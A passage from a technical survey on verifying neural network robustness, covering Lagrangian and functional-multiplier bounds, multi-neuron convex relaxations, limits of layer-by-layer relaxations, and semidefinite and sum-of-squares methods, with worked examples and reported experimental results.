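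Groups of two are a practical compromise. For each pair, the projection is a polygon, and the minimum lies at a corner, at a point where an edge crosses an axis, or at the origin. If E has m columns, the polygon has at most 2m corners, and finding all the candidates takes about m log m steps. After optimising the Lagrange multipliers with pairs, the algorithm merges groups in the last layers into blocks of up to 20 neurons and solves these with integer programming. The integer solver can stop early as long as the verifier uses the solver's lower bound rather than the best solution found so far.

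The method improved results much more on one network than on another. On a small convolutional digit classifier with pixel changes of up to 0.12, it proved 52.6% of images robust in an average of 38 seconds each, compared with 16.6% in 6 seconds for ordinary decomposition. On a fully connected network with eight layers of 100 neurons, it proved 21.8%, compared with 19.1%. β-CROWN, which also splits the problem into cases, proved 72.7% and 62.0% on these two networks, so tighter bounds alone were less effective than bounds combined with splitting.

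### Functions as prices

In the standard Lagrangian, each constraint contributes a term that is linear in its violation. *Make Sure You're Unsure* (Berrada, Dathathri and colleagues, 2021) replaces this term for the constraint z = x with φ(z) − φ(x), where φ can be any function. The new term is zero whenever z = x, so weak duality still holds, and a linear φ gives back the standard term.

Functional prices can raise the best attainable bound even if every neuron keeps its own interval. In the running example, take

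```
φ₁(z₁) = −z₁/2 − z₁²/2      for the equation z₁ = x
φ₂(z₂) =  z₂/2 + z₂²/2      for the equation z₂ = −x
```

The multiplier terms on the input side are −φ₁(x) − φ₂(−x). The squares cancel, leaving x, which cancels the −x in the objective. The first neuron's term is |z₁|/2 − z₁²/2, which has a minimum of 0 on [−1, 1]. The second neuron's term is −|z₂|/2 + z₂²/2, which has a minimum of −1/8 at z₂ = ±1/2. The bound is −1/8 + 1/4 = 1/8, which is positive and proves the property. The squares helped because z₁² = z₂² in the real network, a relation that linear multipliers cannot use.

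Berrada and colleagues prove that the best price functions always close the gap. The ideal price function for a layer maps the layer's values to the margin that the rest of the network would produce from them. With these functions, every inner problem except the first has a minimum of zero, but the first is the original verification problem and is no easier to solve. Useful price functions close part of the gap while keeping the inner problems easier than the original. In the running example, the squares cancelled and left problems in one variable. With many inputs, the squares usually do not cancel, and minimising a non-convex quadratic function over a box is itself NP-hard.

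Berrada and colleagues developed the method for networks with random weights, where the property to be verified concerns an average over many runs. On one such network for handwritten digits, they raised the proportion of images proved robust from 60.2% to 74.6%, using fairly simple multiplier functions. While searching for good multipliers, their algorithm can solve the inner problems approximately, because errors at this stage only lead to worse multipliers. For the final bound, it must solve the inner problems exactly or bound them in the direction that keeps the result valid.

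## The limit of separate relaxations and what joint relaxations add

The methods of the last two sections mostly relax one neuron at a time, and their best primal and dual bounds are equal for the same pre-activation bounds. On the running example, this limit is −1/4, which is 1/2 below the true minimum. That network is contrived, so its gap may not matter for trained networks. Early verifiers also took shortcuts, such as fixing the slope of every lower line in advance, so a better solver might have closed most of their gap.

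### Solving the best separate relaxation exactly

Salman and colleagues tested this in 2019 without the shortcuts. They used linear programs to find the tightest pre-activation bounds that the triangles allow, then solved a final program for each rival class. No method that relaxes neurons separately in this way can give a higher bound, however well it chooses its slopes. The experiments, on MNIST and CIFAR-10 classifiers, took the 22 CPU-years mentioned earlier.

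They compared the result with Wong and Kolter's bound propagation, with an attack, and with the integer programs of Tjeng and colleagues, each run for at most an hour. The table covers a digit classifier with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. Each figure is the share of test images that the network misclassifies or could misclassify after the allowed change to each pixel. The attack gives a lower bound on this share, and the two relaxations give upper bounds.

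| Training | Change per pixel | Attack | Integer program | Best separate relaxation | Bound propagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.02 | 10.06% | 10.16–13.48% | 26.41% | 35.11% |
| Ordinary | 0.03 | 20.37% | 20.43–48.67% | 65.70% | 75.85% |
| Adversarial examples | 0.1 | 15.86% | 16.25–34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% |
| Dual bound | 0.1 | 13.39% | 14.45% | 17.24% | 18.32% |
| Dual bound | 0.3 | 57.29% | 59.85% | 60.17% | 66.85% |

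(A range means that the integer solver ran out of time on some images.)

In the first row, bound propagation overstates the true share by 22 to 25 percentage points. Solving the relaxation's linear programs exactly removes only 8.7 of those points. The rest of the error comes from the relaxation itself, so a better solver could not reduce it. In the last row, the exact solution removes almost all of the error, but that network misclassifies 39% of the images even without an attack.

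A second experiment measured the smallest pixel change that fools a classifier. Binary search over the relaxations gave a certified radius, below which no change can succeed, and the attack gave an upper bound. The upper bound was 1.5 to 5 times the certified radius for digit classifiers with ordinary or adversarial training, less than 1.5 times for digit classifiers trained with the dual bound, and 1.5 to 2 times for all the CIFAR-10 networks. These figures are medians over only ten images per dataset. A weak attack could account for part of the ratio, though probably not much, because the attack came within three percentage points of the exact share in the first experiment where the integer program found it.

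### A function that defeats the triangle relaxation

The gap depends on the network as well as on the function it computes. For instance, a network can output the constant 1/4 without any neurons, and it then has no relaxation gap. This raises the question of whether every function has a network that the triangle relaxation bounds exactly.

Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*, prove that this is impossible even for the maximum of two numbers. The simplest network for it uses the identity

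```
max(x₁, x₂)  =  x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂)
```

On the unit square, the pre-activation x₁ − x₂ ranges from −1 to 1, so the triangle's upper side is (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2. The relaxed output can therefore reach (x₁ + x₂ + 1)/2, which is 3/2 at the corner (1, 1), although the true maximum is 1.

No choice of network avoids this loss on every box. Any finite ReLU network has finitely many linear pieces, so some small square centred on the line x₁ = x₂ contains no bend except along that line. Baader and colleagues show that replacing the whole network with the formula above does not loosen the triangle bound on this square. The bound for the formula is still inexact there, by half the side length of the box being checked.

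The theorem requires exactness on every box, so it leaves open how small the error can be. Baader and colleagues cite an earlier result that, for any continuous function and any tolerance, some ReLU network exists for which even interval arithmetic gives the function's range to within that tolerance. But such networks may be much larger than the ones people train.

### Relaxing several neurons together

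A joint relaxation encloses the possible values of several neurons in one convex set. In the running example, the convex hull of the bent path of feasible points (x, a₁, a₂) is the triangle with corners (−1, 0, 1), (0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0). Each corner satisfies a₁ − a₂ = x, so every weighted average of the corners does too. The margin a₁ − a₂ − x + 1/4 is therefore 1/4 on the whole triangle, and the bound is exact. With the separate triangle relaxations, the margin was smallest at (0, 0, 1/2), which lies outside the hull because it violates a₁ − a₂ = x.

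The same argument works for any network with one hidden layer. The margin is a linear function of the input and the activations, and a linear function has the same minimum over a set as over its convex hull. The difficulty is computing the hull, which may have exponentially many corners and faces.

Singh, Ganvir and colleagues proposed a compromise called k-ReLU in *Beyond the Single Neuron Convex Barrier for Neural Network Certification* (2019). It computes hulls for small groups of k neurons from the same layer. Each hull has 2k dimensions, one for each pre-activation and each activation. A verifier adds the inequalities of all the groups to its linear program.

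The joint hull would be no tighter than the separate triangles if each pre-activation had only its own interval, so k-ReLU also bounds sums and differences of pre-activations. For two neurons, these are z₁ + z₂ and z₁ − z₂. Together with the separate bounds, they give eight inequalities that describe an octagon. In the running example, z₁ + z₂ is always zero, so the octagon shrinks to the diagonal on which the actual pre-activations lie. A group of k neurons needs 3ᵏ − 1 such inequalities, which is 26 for three neurons and 242 for five.

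k-ReLU can verify many more images than separate relaxations. According to *A Primer on Multi-Neuron Relaxation-based Adversarial Robustness Certification* (2021), it certified 506 input regions on one network, compared with 316 for RefineZono, a verifier based on single-neuron relaxations. But it solves an exact convex-hull problem for every group, which limits both the size and the number of groups. A layer of 100 neurons already has 161,700 possible groups of three.

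Müller, Makarchuk and colleagues (2021), in *PRIMA*, replaced the exact hulls with approximations that take polynomial time. For each group, typically of three to five neurons, PRIMA proceeds as follows:

1. It encloses the possible pre-activations using bounds on their sums and differences, as in k-ReLU.
2. It splits this region where a pre-activation is zero, so that every ReLU in the group is linear on each part.
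3. It combines the parts into one convex region that contains them all, adding the activations one at a time to keep the hull problems small.

PRIMA also limits the number of groups by dividing each layer into blocks and restricting how much the groups within a block overlap. Müller and colleagues report that it can process up to 100 times as many groups as earlier work. Compared with existing verifiers, it proved robustness for up to 14% more images on ReLU networks, 30% more on sigmoid networks and 34% more on tanh networks. It took a few minutes to verify a driving network with more than 100,000 neurons.

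### One neuron over all its inputs

Grouping neurons does not tighten the bound for the maximum of two numbers, because that network has only one unstable neuron. k-ReLU reduces to the triangle relaxation and still gives a bound of 3/2. The triangle relaxation is loose because it depends on x₁ and x₂ only through their difference. At the corner (1, 1) the difference is 0, and the triangle allows an activation of 1/2.

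Ross Anderson, Joey Huchette and colleagues (a different Anderson from the one behind the iris experiment) proposed a formulation that instead takes the hull of one neuron over its whole input vector. Let the neuron compute a = ReLU(wᵀx + b), where each input xᵢ lies in an interval. Write Lᵢ for the end of the interval at which wᵢxᵢ is smallest and Uᵢ for the end at which it is largest. With δ as the binary variable for "on", the formulation has one inequality for every subset I of the inputs:

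```
a  ≤  sum over i in I of      wᵢ(xᵢ − Lᵢ(1 − δ))
    + sum over i not in I of  δ·wᵢUᵢ
    + δ·b
```

If δ = 1, the right-hand side is at least wᵀx + b, because each wᵢUᵢ is at least wᵢxᵢ. If δ = 0, it is a sum of nonnegative terms wᵢ(xᵢ − Lᵢ). So the inequality never excludes a real run of the network. The empty subset and the full subset give the two upper constraints of the big-M encoding with interval bounds, and the other subsets give new constraints.

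For ReLU(x₁ − x₂) on the unit square, the subset {1} gives a ≤ x₁ and the subset {2} gives a ≤ 1 − x₂. The second inequality alone bounds x₂ + a by 1, its exact maximum. But the formulation does not improve on −1/4 in the running example, because each neuron there has a single input, so its hull is the ordinary triangle.

A neuron with 100 inputs has 2¹⁰⁰ subsets, or about 10³⁰, so no solver can include all the inequalities. But for any given x and δ, the strictest one can be found with one comparison per input. Each input contributes either wᵢ(xᵢ − Lᵢ(1 − δ)) or δ·wᵢUᵢ to the right-hand side, and the strictest inequality uses the smaller of the two. At the problematic point x₁ = x₂ = 1 with a = δ = 1/2, this gives the subset {2}, whose inequality requires a ≤ 0. A solver can therefore start with the big-M relaxation, add the inequality that its solution violates most, and solve again.

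Tjandraatmadja and colleagues (2020) eliminated δ from the formulation, which halves the number of variables in the linear program without changing the set of inputs and activations it describes. They also developed a faster method based on bound propagation. De Palma, Behl and colleagues (2021) say in *Scaling the Convex Barrier with Sparse Dual Algorithms* that this method's bounds can be worse than those of the full triangle relaxation, because it uses only two of the inequalities per neuron at once.

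De Palma and colleagues solved the tighter relaxation through its Lagrangian dual. Each inequality has its own multiplier, so there are exponentially many, but a multiplier of zero requires no memory or computation. Their Active Set method begins with the multipliers of the big-M relaxation and keeps all the others at zero. It periodically adds multipliers for the inequalities that the current inner solution violates most. A second method, Saddle Point, stores only certain sums of multipliers, so its memory use does not grow with the number of inequalities. It usually needs more steps to reach equally tight bounds.

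On a CIFAR-10 classifier, 600 steps of Active Set gave better average bounds than the commercial solver Gurobi did with one extra inequality per neuron, in about a twentieth of the time. Active Set ran on a graphics processor and Gurobi on a CPU, but a CPU version of Active Set also beat Gurobi. The bounds were then used in a branch-and-bound verifier. The table shows averages for 100 hard but true robustness properties of a network with 3,172 ReLUs, with a limit of one hour per property.

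| Source of the bounds | Time | Subproblems | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triangles, Lagrangian decomposition | 884 s | 82,699 | 22% |
| Triangles, big-M dual | 827 s | 68,582 | 19% |
| Tighter relaxation, Active Set with 100 steps | 422 s | 9,472 | 7% |
| Tighter relaxation, Gurobi | 949 s | 1,572 | 15% |

Comparing the second and third rows is the most informative, because both methods use the same kind of dual solver. The extra inequalities cut the number of subproblems by a factor of seven and halved the time. Tightening the bounds further by running Active Set for more steps saved time only up to a point. In a variant that used the bounds that are faster to compute on easy subproblems, the average time fell from 415 to 360 seconds when Active Set took 600 steps instead of 100, but rose to 463 seconds with 1,650 steps.

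### Why relaxing whole layers is still not enough

The hull of a whole layer is exact for one hidden layer, so one might expect it to be exact for deeper networks too, if only someone could compute it. Mao and colleagues prove that it is not. Their example has two inputs between −1 and 1:

```
u₁ = ReLU(−x₁ − 1.5x₂ − 0.5)
u₂ = ReLU(−x₁ + 1.5x₂ − 0.5)
f  = |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|
```

A second hidden layer computes each absolute value with two ReLUs. The true minimum of f is 1. If u₁ and u₂ are both positive, their sum is −2x₁ − 1, which is at most 1, so f = 2 − u₁ − u₂ is at least 1. If either is zero, its term contributes 1, so f is again at least 1.

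The input (−1, −1) produces u = (2, 0), and (−1, 1) produces u = (0, 2). Any convex set that contains both points also contains their midpoint (1, 1), where f is 0, although no input produces it. The relaxation of the second layer cannot remove this point, since it must be valid for every u that the relaxation of the first layer allows. The certified minimum is therefore at most 0. If the property were f > 1/2, the margin would have a true minimum of 1/2 but a lower bound of at most −1/2, so the verifier could not prove the property even though it is true.

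The same construction can give an error of any size on any input polytope with more than one point, because multiplying the output weights by 1,000 multiplies the error by 1,000. A large error means little by itself, since the same scaling also multiplies the margin. Mao and colleagues therefore prove a second theorem, about relative error, which shows that the certified range of the output can be wider than the true range by any factor.

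Relaxing several consecutive layers together does not solve the problem either, even if a method computes the exact hull of any r consecutive layers. One can insert layers between the two halves of the example that pass u₁ and u₂ on unchanged, which ReLUs can do because both values are non-negative. With enough of these layers, no r consecutive layers include parts of both halves, and the point (1, 1) remains feasible. The argument still works if r grows with the network, as long as it stays below a fixed fraction of the depth, even 99%. A hull over all the layers together is always exact, but computing its lowest output is the original verification problem. Mao and colleagues extend the theorem to sigmoid and tanh networks, and have formalised their proofs in the proof assistant Lean.

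This theorem does not assume that P differs from NP, as the limit that NP-hardness places on polynomial-time relaxations does. It also covers relaxations that require too much computation to be practical. As with the hardness results, the theorem concerns networks constructed as worst cases and does not estimate the error on trained networks.

### Two ways to restore exactness

Mao and colleagues also prove that adding a few neurons to the end of any network can make the best layer-by-layer relaxation exact. Let y be the original output, with minimum m and maximum n over the input set. The modified network outputs

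```
m + ReLU(y − m) − ReLU(y − n)
```

This formula equals y when y lies between m and n, so the function does not change on the input set. Outside that range, the formula clips y to m or n. The difference between the two ReLUs always lies between 0 and n − m. Both bounds are linear inequalities, so they also hold on the joint hull, and the relaxed output stays within the true range.

This does not contradict NP-hardness, because constructing the modified network uses m, which is the answer to the verification problem. Using a guess instead of m would require proving that the output never falls below the guess, which is again a verification problem.

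Mao and colleagues present this theorem as something no single-neuron relaxation can match, citing the impossibility result for the maximum. The two results are not directly comparable, because the clipping construction is for one fixed input set, while the impossibility result requires exactness on every box. For a fixed input set, even interval arithmetic becomes exact if the two ReLUs come one after the other:

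```
m + ReLU(n − m − ReLU(n − y))
```

The inner ReLU is never negative, so the outer one lies between 0 and n − m. For the running example, m = n = 1/4, and interval arithmetic on the modified network gives exactly 1/4 instead of −7/4. As before, constructing the modified network requires already knowing the answer.

The other approach is to divide the input set into convex pieces. If the set of possible values after every layer is convex for each piece, the hulls contain no unreachable values and the layer-by-layer bound is exact. In the two-input example, dividing the square by the signs of the two first-layer pre-activations gives four pieces. The possible values of (u₁, u₂) form a triangle on one piece, a line segment on each of two others, and a single point on the fourth. The minimum of f is 1 on the first three pieces and 2 on the fourth, so the overall bound is exactly 1.

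This does not contradict hardness either, because the number of pieces can grow exponentially and computing each piece's hull can require a lot of computation. But joint relaxations may need far fewer pieces. For the maximum of d inputs between 0 and 1, a standard network compares the inputs one after another. According to Mao and colleagues, a verifier with separate relaxations must examine 2^(d−1) cases to obtain exact bounds, or 524,288 for 20 inputs. The best layer-by-layer relaxation does not need to split the problem into cases. A verifier that only needs a positive lower bound may stop much earlier than one that needs exact bounds.

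### Choosing a few neurons to relax together

Joint relaxations take a lot of computation, so a verifier may do better to apply them only where they help most. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* does this in the verifier Marabou. The method starts with ordinary bound propagation and estimates, for each unstable neuron, how much fixing it on or off would change the output range. It then selects two or three neurons from one layer and generates joint inequalities for them. It stops at three because the number of sums and differences to bound grows from 4 for two neurons to 20 for three and 72 for four.

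The method tightens each inequality by computing a bound for every on/off combination of the selected neurons and keeping the weakest, which is valid in all cases. It then solves linear programs with the new inequalities to improve the bounds throughout the network. The procedure can repeat up to ten times.

The paper illustrates this with a small network whose output should never be negative. Bound propagation gives a lower bound of −0.15. Eight joint inequalities for two neurons raise the bound to 0.1, which proves the property. Adding four inequalities for another pair of neurons does not improve it.

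The main experiment tested Marabou on 344 robustness problems for small digit classifiers, with a time limit of almost four hours each. Marabou solved 202 with ordinary bound propagation and 301 with the partial method. It solved only 94 when it generated joint inequalities for nearly all neurons, because computing them took too long. Most of the improvement came from a network with eight layers of 100 neurons. On that network, the partial method solved 98 of 100 problems, bound propagation solved 33, and the full joint method solved none.

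The baseline was bound propagation with fixed slopes on a dual-core machine, so the experiment does not show how the method compares with verifiers that run on graphics processors, such as α,β-CROWN. Selecting only a few neurons did not always solve the most problems. On a network that multiplies neuron values together and applies a softmax, the full joint method solved all 36 problems, while the partial method solved 29 and bound propagation 10. The full method averaged 6,485 seconds per solved problem, compared with 54 for the partial method.

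## Quadratic encodings and semidefinite relaxations

The joint relaxations in the last section describe groups of neurons with linear inequalities. Products of variables can also express how neurons depend on one another. In the running example, at most one of the two ReLUs is on at any input, so a₁a₂ = 0, which does not follow from the separate intervals for the two neurons. Methods that use such products start from the quadratic form of the ReLU given earlier:

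```
a ≥ 0,    a ≥ z,    a(a − z) = 0
```

Bounds on an input can also be written as a quadratic constraint, since l ≤ x ≤ u holds exactly when (x − l)(x − u) ≤ 0, which rearranges to x² ≤ (l + u)x − lu.

### Lifting products into a matrix

*Lifting* treats every product of two variables as a new variable. For the running example, put the number 1 and the variables into a vector v = (1, x, a₁, a₂) and let P = vvᵀ, the matrix of all pairwise products:

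```
        1      x      a₁     a₂
1       1      x      a₁     a₂
x       x      x²     xa₁    xa₂
a₁      a₁     xa₁    a₁²    a₁a₂
a₂      a₂     xa₂    a₁a₂   a₂²
```

The equation a₁(a₁ − x) = 0 now requires the entry for a₁² to equal the entry for xa₁, which is a linear constraint on P. The objective and all the other constraints are also linear in P. The only remaining non-convex constraint is that P must have the form vvᵀ.

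A symmetric matrix P is *positive semidefinite* if wᵀPw ≥ 0 for every vector w. Every matrix vvᵀ is positive semidefinite, because wᵀvvᵀw = (wᵀv)². A positive semidefinite matrix with a 1 in its top left corner has the form vvᵀ exactly when its rank is one. The positive semidefinite matrices form a convex set, because the condition wᵀPw ≥ 0 is linear in P for each w. Requiring rank one makes the set non-convex, since the average of two rank-one matrices usually has rank two. *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples* (Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) therefore drops the rank requirement and keeps the other constraints, which gives a semidefinite program that standard solvers can handle in polynomial time.

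After this step, the entry for x² need not equal the square of the entry for x, but it cannot be smaller. More generally, if a linear expression q in the variables has value c, positive semidefiniteness makes the lifted value of (q − c)² non-negative. This value equals the lifted value of q² minus c², so the lifted value of q² is at least c².

This gives an upper limit on each activation. Write Z for the lifted square of z. The ReLU equation makes the lifted square of a − z/2 equal to Z/4, so (a − z/2)² ≤ Z/4 and

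```
a  ≤  (z + √Z)/2
```

If Z equalled z², the right-hand side would be max(0, z). The relaxation is loose when Z exceeds z², and the only direct upper bound on Z is Z ≤ (l + u)z − lu.

### One neuron, two neurons, many neurons

For a single ReLU, the semidefinite relaxation is no better than the triangle. With l = −1, u = 3 and z = 0, it allows an activation of up to √3/2, or about 0.87, while the triangle allows up to 0.75. The two limits at z = 0 are equal only when l = −u. Brown and colleagues note that later work adds each neuron's triangle inequality to the semidefinite program for this reason.

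The advantage appears with several neurons. Raghunathan and colleagues use an example with two inputs and the activations a₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and a₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), where the goal is to maximise a₁ + a₂. With both inputs between −1 and 1, the true maximum is 2. Each pre-activation ranges from −2 to 2, so the triangles allow a₁ + a₂ to reach x₁ + 2, which is 3 at x₁ = 1. In the semidefinite relaxation, the identity

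```
(x₁ + x₂)² + (x₁ − x₂)²  =  2x₁² + 2x₂²
```

also holds for the lifted squares, so Z₁ + Z₂ ≤ 4. The two pre-activations cannot both have a lifted square of 4. The sum √Z₁ + √Z₂ is then at most 2√2, and the bound on a₁ + a₂ is 1 + √2, or about 2.41.

The difference grows with the number of inputs. Raghunathan and colleagues consider a layer of m neurons with d inputs between −1 and 1 and random weights of −1 or 1, and again maximise the sum of the activations. The triangle bound is at least md/2. With high probability, the semidefinite bound is at most a constant times m√d + d√m. If m = d, the ratio of the triangle bound to the semidefinite bound grows at least in proportion to √d.

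The running example falls between these cases. Its second neuron has pre-activation −x, whose lifted square is also at most 1, so a₂ ≤ (1 − x)/2. This is exactly the upper side of its triangle, so the lower bound is −1/4, as with the triangles. The relaxation attains it at

```
        1      x      a₁     a₂
1       1      0      0      1/2
x       0      1      0     −1/2
a₁      0      0      0      0
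a₂      1/2   −1/2    0      1/2
```

This matrix is the average of vvᵀ for the two vectors (1, −1, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 0, 0). The first vector contains the values the network actually computes at x = −1. The second has x = 1 and a₁ = 0, although the network computes a₁ = 1 at that input. The second vector therefore violates a₁ ≥ x, but the relaxation imposes this inequality only on the average of the two vectors, where it becomes 0 ≥ 0.

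### Early results on digit classifiers

Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang had published an earlier semidefinite method, known as Certify, that bounds the largest gradient of a network and works only with one hidden layer. Their new relaxation handles any number of layers. They compared both methods with the triangle relaxation on 1,000 handwritten digits, allowing each pixel to change by up to 0.1. The table gives the share of images for which an attack succeeded and the share that each method failed to prove robust.

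| Network and training | Attack | Semidefinite relaxation | Triangles | Certify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer, trained with Certify's bound | 15% | 20% | 97% | 35% |
| One hidden layer, trained with Wong and Kolter's dual bound | 18% | 20% | 22% | 93% |
| Three hidden layers, trained on adversarial examples | 9% | 18% | 100% | not applicable |

The semidefinite relaxation gave useful bounds on all three networks, whereas the triangle relaxation and Certify each did well only on the network trained for it. The third row overstates the semidefinite relaxation's advantage over the triangle relaxation, because both used pre-activation bounds from interval arithmetic, and tighter bounds would have helped the triangle relaxation. In the first row, interval arithmetic gives the exact pre-activation ranges, so the 97% is due to the triangle relaxation itself.

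The semidefinite program also depends on such bounds. Without the quadratic constraints on the hidden layers, it failed on more than 90% of the images. The semidefinite program took about 25 minutes per image on a four-core processor, compared with 5 minutes for the triangle relaxation.

### An exact convex problem that is still hard

The false solution of the running example mixes a real run with an impossible one. A stronger condition on the matrix can exclude every such mixture. We first split each pre-activation z into a positive part p = a and a negative part m = a − z, as in the earlier variant of the product constraint, and write the inputs and inequalities with non-negative variables too. The condition is that the matrix must be *completely positive*, meaning that it is a sum of matrices vvᵀ where each vector v has only non-negative entries.

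Brown and colleagues proved that minimising the margin over completely positive matrices, subject only to linear constraints, gives exactly the true minimum. Their formulation includes each linear equation wᵀλ = b of the original problem twice, once for the variables λ and once for the lifted squares, as wᵀΛw = b², where Λ contains the lifted products. The argument then runs as follows:

1. Write the matrix as a sum of terms vvᵀ with v = (ξₖ, λₖ) and no negative entries. The sum of (wᵀλₖ − ξₖb)² over all terms is b² − 2b² + b² = 0, so every term satisfies wᵀλₖ = ξₖb.
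2. For each neuron, the lifted product of p and m is zero. It is a sum of non-negative numbers, one for each term, so the product is zero in every term.
3. Dividing a term by ξₖ therefore gives a real run of the network on an allowed input. (Terms with ξₖ = 0 do not affect the objective.)
4. The weights ξₖ² add up to 1, so the objective is a weighted average of real margins and cannot be below the true minimum.

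The completely positive matrices form a convex set, so the reformulated problem is convex, but it is still NP-hard because it is equivalent to verification. Convexity ensures that every local minimum is global, but a solver also needs an efficient way to test whether a point is feasible, and for completely positive matrices this test is itself NP-hard. The reformulation moves the difficulty from the ReLU equations to the constraint that the matrix be completely positive. Similarly, the ideal functional multipliers of Berrada and colleagues give an exact dual bound that is as hard to compute as the original minimum.

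### Requiring products to be non-negative

Every completely positive matrix is positive semidefinite and has no negative entries. A matrix with these two properties is called *doubly non-negative*, and solvers can impose both conditions in polynomial time. Doubly non-negative matrices with up to four rows are always completely positive, but larger ones need not be, so replacing complete positivity with double non-negativity gives a relaxation.

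It is exact on the running example. Let

```
p₁ = a₁,     m₁ = a₁ − x
p₂ = a₂,     m₂ = a₂ + x
```

and let d = g − 1/4 = a₁ − a₂ − x. Substituting the definitions shows that d = m₁ − p₂ and also d = p₁ − m₂. Multiplying the two expressions gives

```
d²  =  (m₁ − p₂)(p₁ − m₂)
    =  p₁m₁ − m₁m₂ − p₁p₂ + p₂m₂
    =  −(m₁m₂ + p₁p₂)
```

where the last line uses the ReLU equations p₁m₁ = 0 and p₂m₂ = 0. Every step is linear in the products, so it also holds for the lifted values. If the lifted m₁m₂ and p₁p₂ must be non-negative, the lifted d² is at most zero. But it is also at least the square of d, so d = 0. Every feasible matrix therefore has a margin of exactly 1/4.

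The false solution above has p₁p₂ = 0 and m₁m₂ = −1/2, so the new condition excludes it. A weaker link between neurons would not have been enough. *Safety Verification and Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks via Quadratic Constraints* (2019) adds a constraint for each pair of neurons, which for ReLU is

```
(a₁ − a₂)(a₁ − a₂ − (z₁ − z₂))  ≤  0
```

This constraint requires the slope of the line between any two points on the ReLU's graph to be between 0 and 1. Its left-hand side is −1/2 at the false solution, so adding the constraint to the basic relaxation still gives −1/4.

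Brown and colleagues tested the doubly non-negative relaxation on 100 random networks with two inputs and ten hidden neurons. It was often exact, while the relaxation of Raghunathan and colleagues never was. Removing the non-negativity condition on the products produced errors of at least 243 times the true minimum.

*(DNN)²* (Zhang, Papalia and colleagues, 2026) aims to compute these bounds faster by writing the matrix as YYᵀ, where Y has only two columns. The number of unknowns then grows in proportion to the number of neurons instead of its square. On 100 small networks of the same kind, the method matched the exact answer from an integer program in 95% of cases. In tests on somewhat wider and deeper networks, the doubly non-negative relaxation itself was exact in all but two instances, while the basic relaxation became looser as the networks grew.

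Factorising the matrix as YYᵀ makes it automatically positive semidefinite, but the problem is no longer convex in Y, so a solver may stop at a local minimum, whose value need not be a valid lower bound. Zhang and colleagues therefore look for Lagrange multipliers that prove the solution globally optimal for the relaxation. Because of the non-negativity conditions, many sets of multipliers can fit the same solution, and the solver's set may fail to prove optimality when another would succeed. Their procedure searches for the multipliers that give the strongest certificate, and it never certified a solution that was not optimal.

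These networks are tiny and have random weights, and Zhang and colleagues leave open whether the relaxation stays close to exact on larger, trained networks. Finding the multipliers also requires solving a semidefinite program as large as the original one, so the factorisation does not yet save time on the proof.

### Proofs by sums of squares

A semidefinite relaxation also has a dual, whose solution can be read as an algebraic proof. For the running example, one such proof is

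```
g  =  1/8 + 2g² + 2(m₁m₂ + p₁p₂)
```

Substituting g = d + 1/4 and m₁m₂ + p₁p₂ = −d² confirms the identity, since the right-hand side becomes 1/8 + 2d² + d + 1/8 − 2d² = d + 1/4. Before the substitution, every term after the 1/8 is non-negative, so g is at least 1/8 and the property holds. Other coefficients give bounds as close to 1/4 as desired.

More generally, suppose the constraints are polynomial inequalities gᵢ ≥ 0 and equations hⱼ = 0. A *sum-of-squares* certificate for the lower bound γ is an identity

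```
margin − γ  =  σ₀ + sum of σᵢgᵢ + sum of τⱼhⱼ
```

in which each σ is a sum of squared polynomials and each τ is any polynomial. (The certificate above also multiplies pairs of inequalities, which is just as valid.) A semidefinite program can search for the largest γ once the degree is limited. At order ω, the terms have degree at most 2ω. Raising the order improves the bound, and under mild conditions it converges to the true minimum. But the matrix has one row for every monomial of degree up to ω. With 100 variables, this is 101 rows at order 1 and 5,151 at order 2.

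It is therefore useful to know when a low order is already exact. *On the Tightness of Semidefinite Relaxations for Certifying Robustness to Adversarial Examples* (2020) studies when the basic relaxation is exact. *Order-2 Tightness of Block-Sparse SOS Relaxations for One-Layer ReLU Network Verification* (Azuma, Kim and Yamashita, 2026) gives conditions under which order 2 is exact for one hidden layer and a box of inputs. The conditions require each unstable neuron to share inputs with at most one other unstable neuron. The certificate can then use a separate block for each neuron or pair instead of one large matrix.

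Each pair must meet two further conditions. The shared inputs must affect both neurons through a single linear combination, and each neuron's own inputs must be able to switch it on or off whatever values the shared inputs take. For example, the pre-activations 2x₁ + x₃ and 2x₂ − x₃, with all inputs between −1 and 1, satisfy both conditions. The running example fails the second because its neurons share their only input. The objective must also depend on the inputs only through the same combinations as the neurons.

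The theorem covers few ordinary networks because every neuron in a fully connected layer usually uses every input. Its conditions also exclude the strongest kinds of dependence between neurons. Azuma and colleagues prove that for each allowed pair, the separate convex hulls of the two neurons, linked by the shared combination, already give the joint hull exactly. A linear program with a few extra variables can describe the same set.

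### Why full semidefinite programs stay small

A linear program for a network with n neurons has a few variables per neuron, but the lifted matrix has about n² entries. With 10,000 neurons, that is 100 million entries, and one copy takes 0.8 gigabytes in double precision. Interior-point solvers must also factorise such matrices at every step, which takes time proportional to n³.

Specialised solvers, such as the one in *Enabling certification of verification-agnostic networks via memory-efficient semidefinite programming* (2020), reduce these computational demands. Even so, *SDP-CROWN* (Chiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) puts the practical limit for full semidefinite relaxations at about 10,000 neurons. Verifiers also need tight pre-activation bounds, and computing them by solving two semidefinite programs per neuron would take far too long.

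### Semidefinite information in bound propagation

SDP-CROWN keeps bound propagation and uses a semidefinite relaxation only to tighten the linear bounds for each layer. It is intended for Euclidean balls of inputs, which limit the sum of the squared changes to the input. Ordinary bound propagation is loose on these sets because it encloses the ball in a box before choosing its linear bounds.

The improvement is easiest to see for a ball of radius ρ around zero. Suppose we want a linear lower bound gᵀx + h on cᵀReLU(x), where the vector g is given and h should be as large as possible. The difference cᵀReLU(x) − gᵀx is a sum with one term per neuron. The term is (cᵢ − gᵢ)|xᵢ| if xᵢ is positive and gᵢ|xᵢ| if it is negative, so it is at least −rᵢ|xᵢ|, where

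```
rᵢ  =  −min(cᵢ − gᵢ, gᵢ, 0)
```

On the box, every |xᵢ| can equal ρ at once, so h must be −ρ(r₁ + … + rₙ). On the ball, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the sum of rᵢ|xᵢ| to ρ times the length of the vector r, so a larger h is valid:

```
h  =  −ρ·√(r₁² + … + rₙ²)
```

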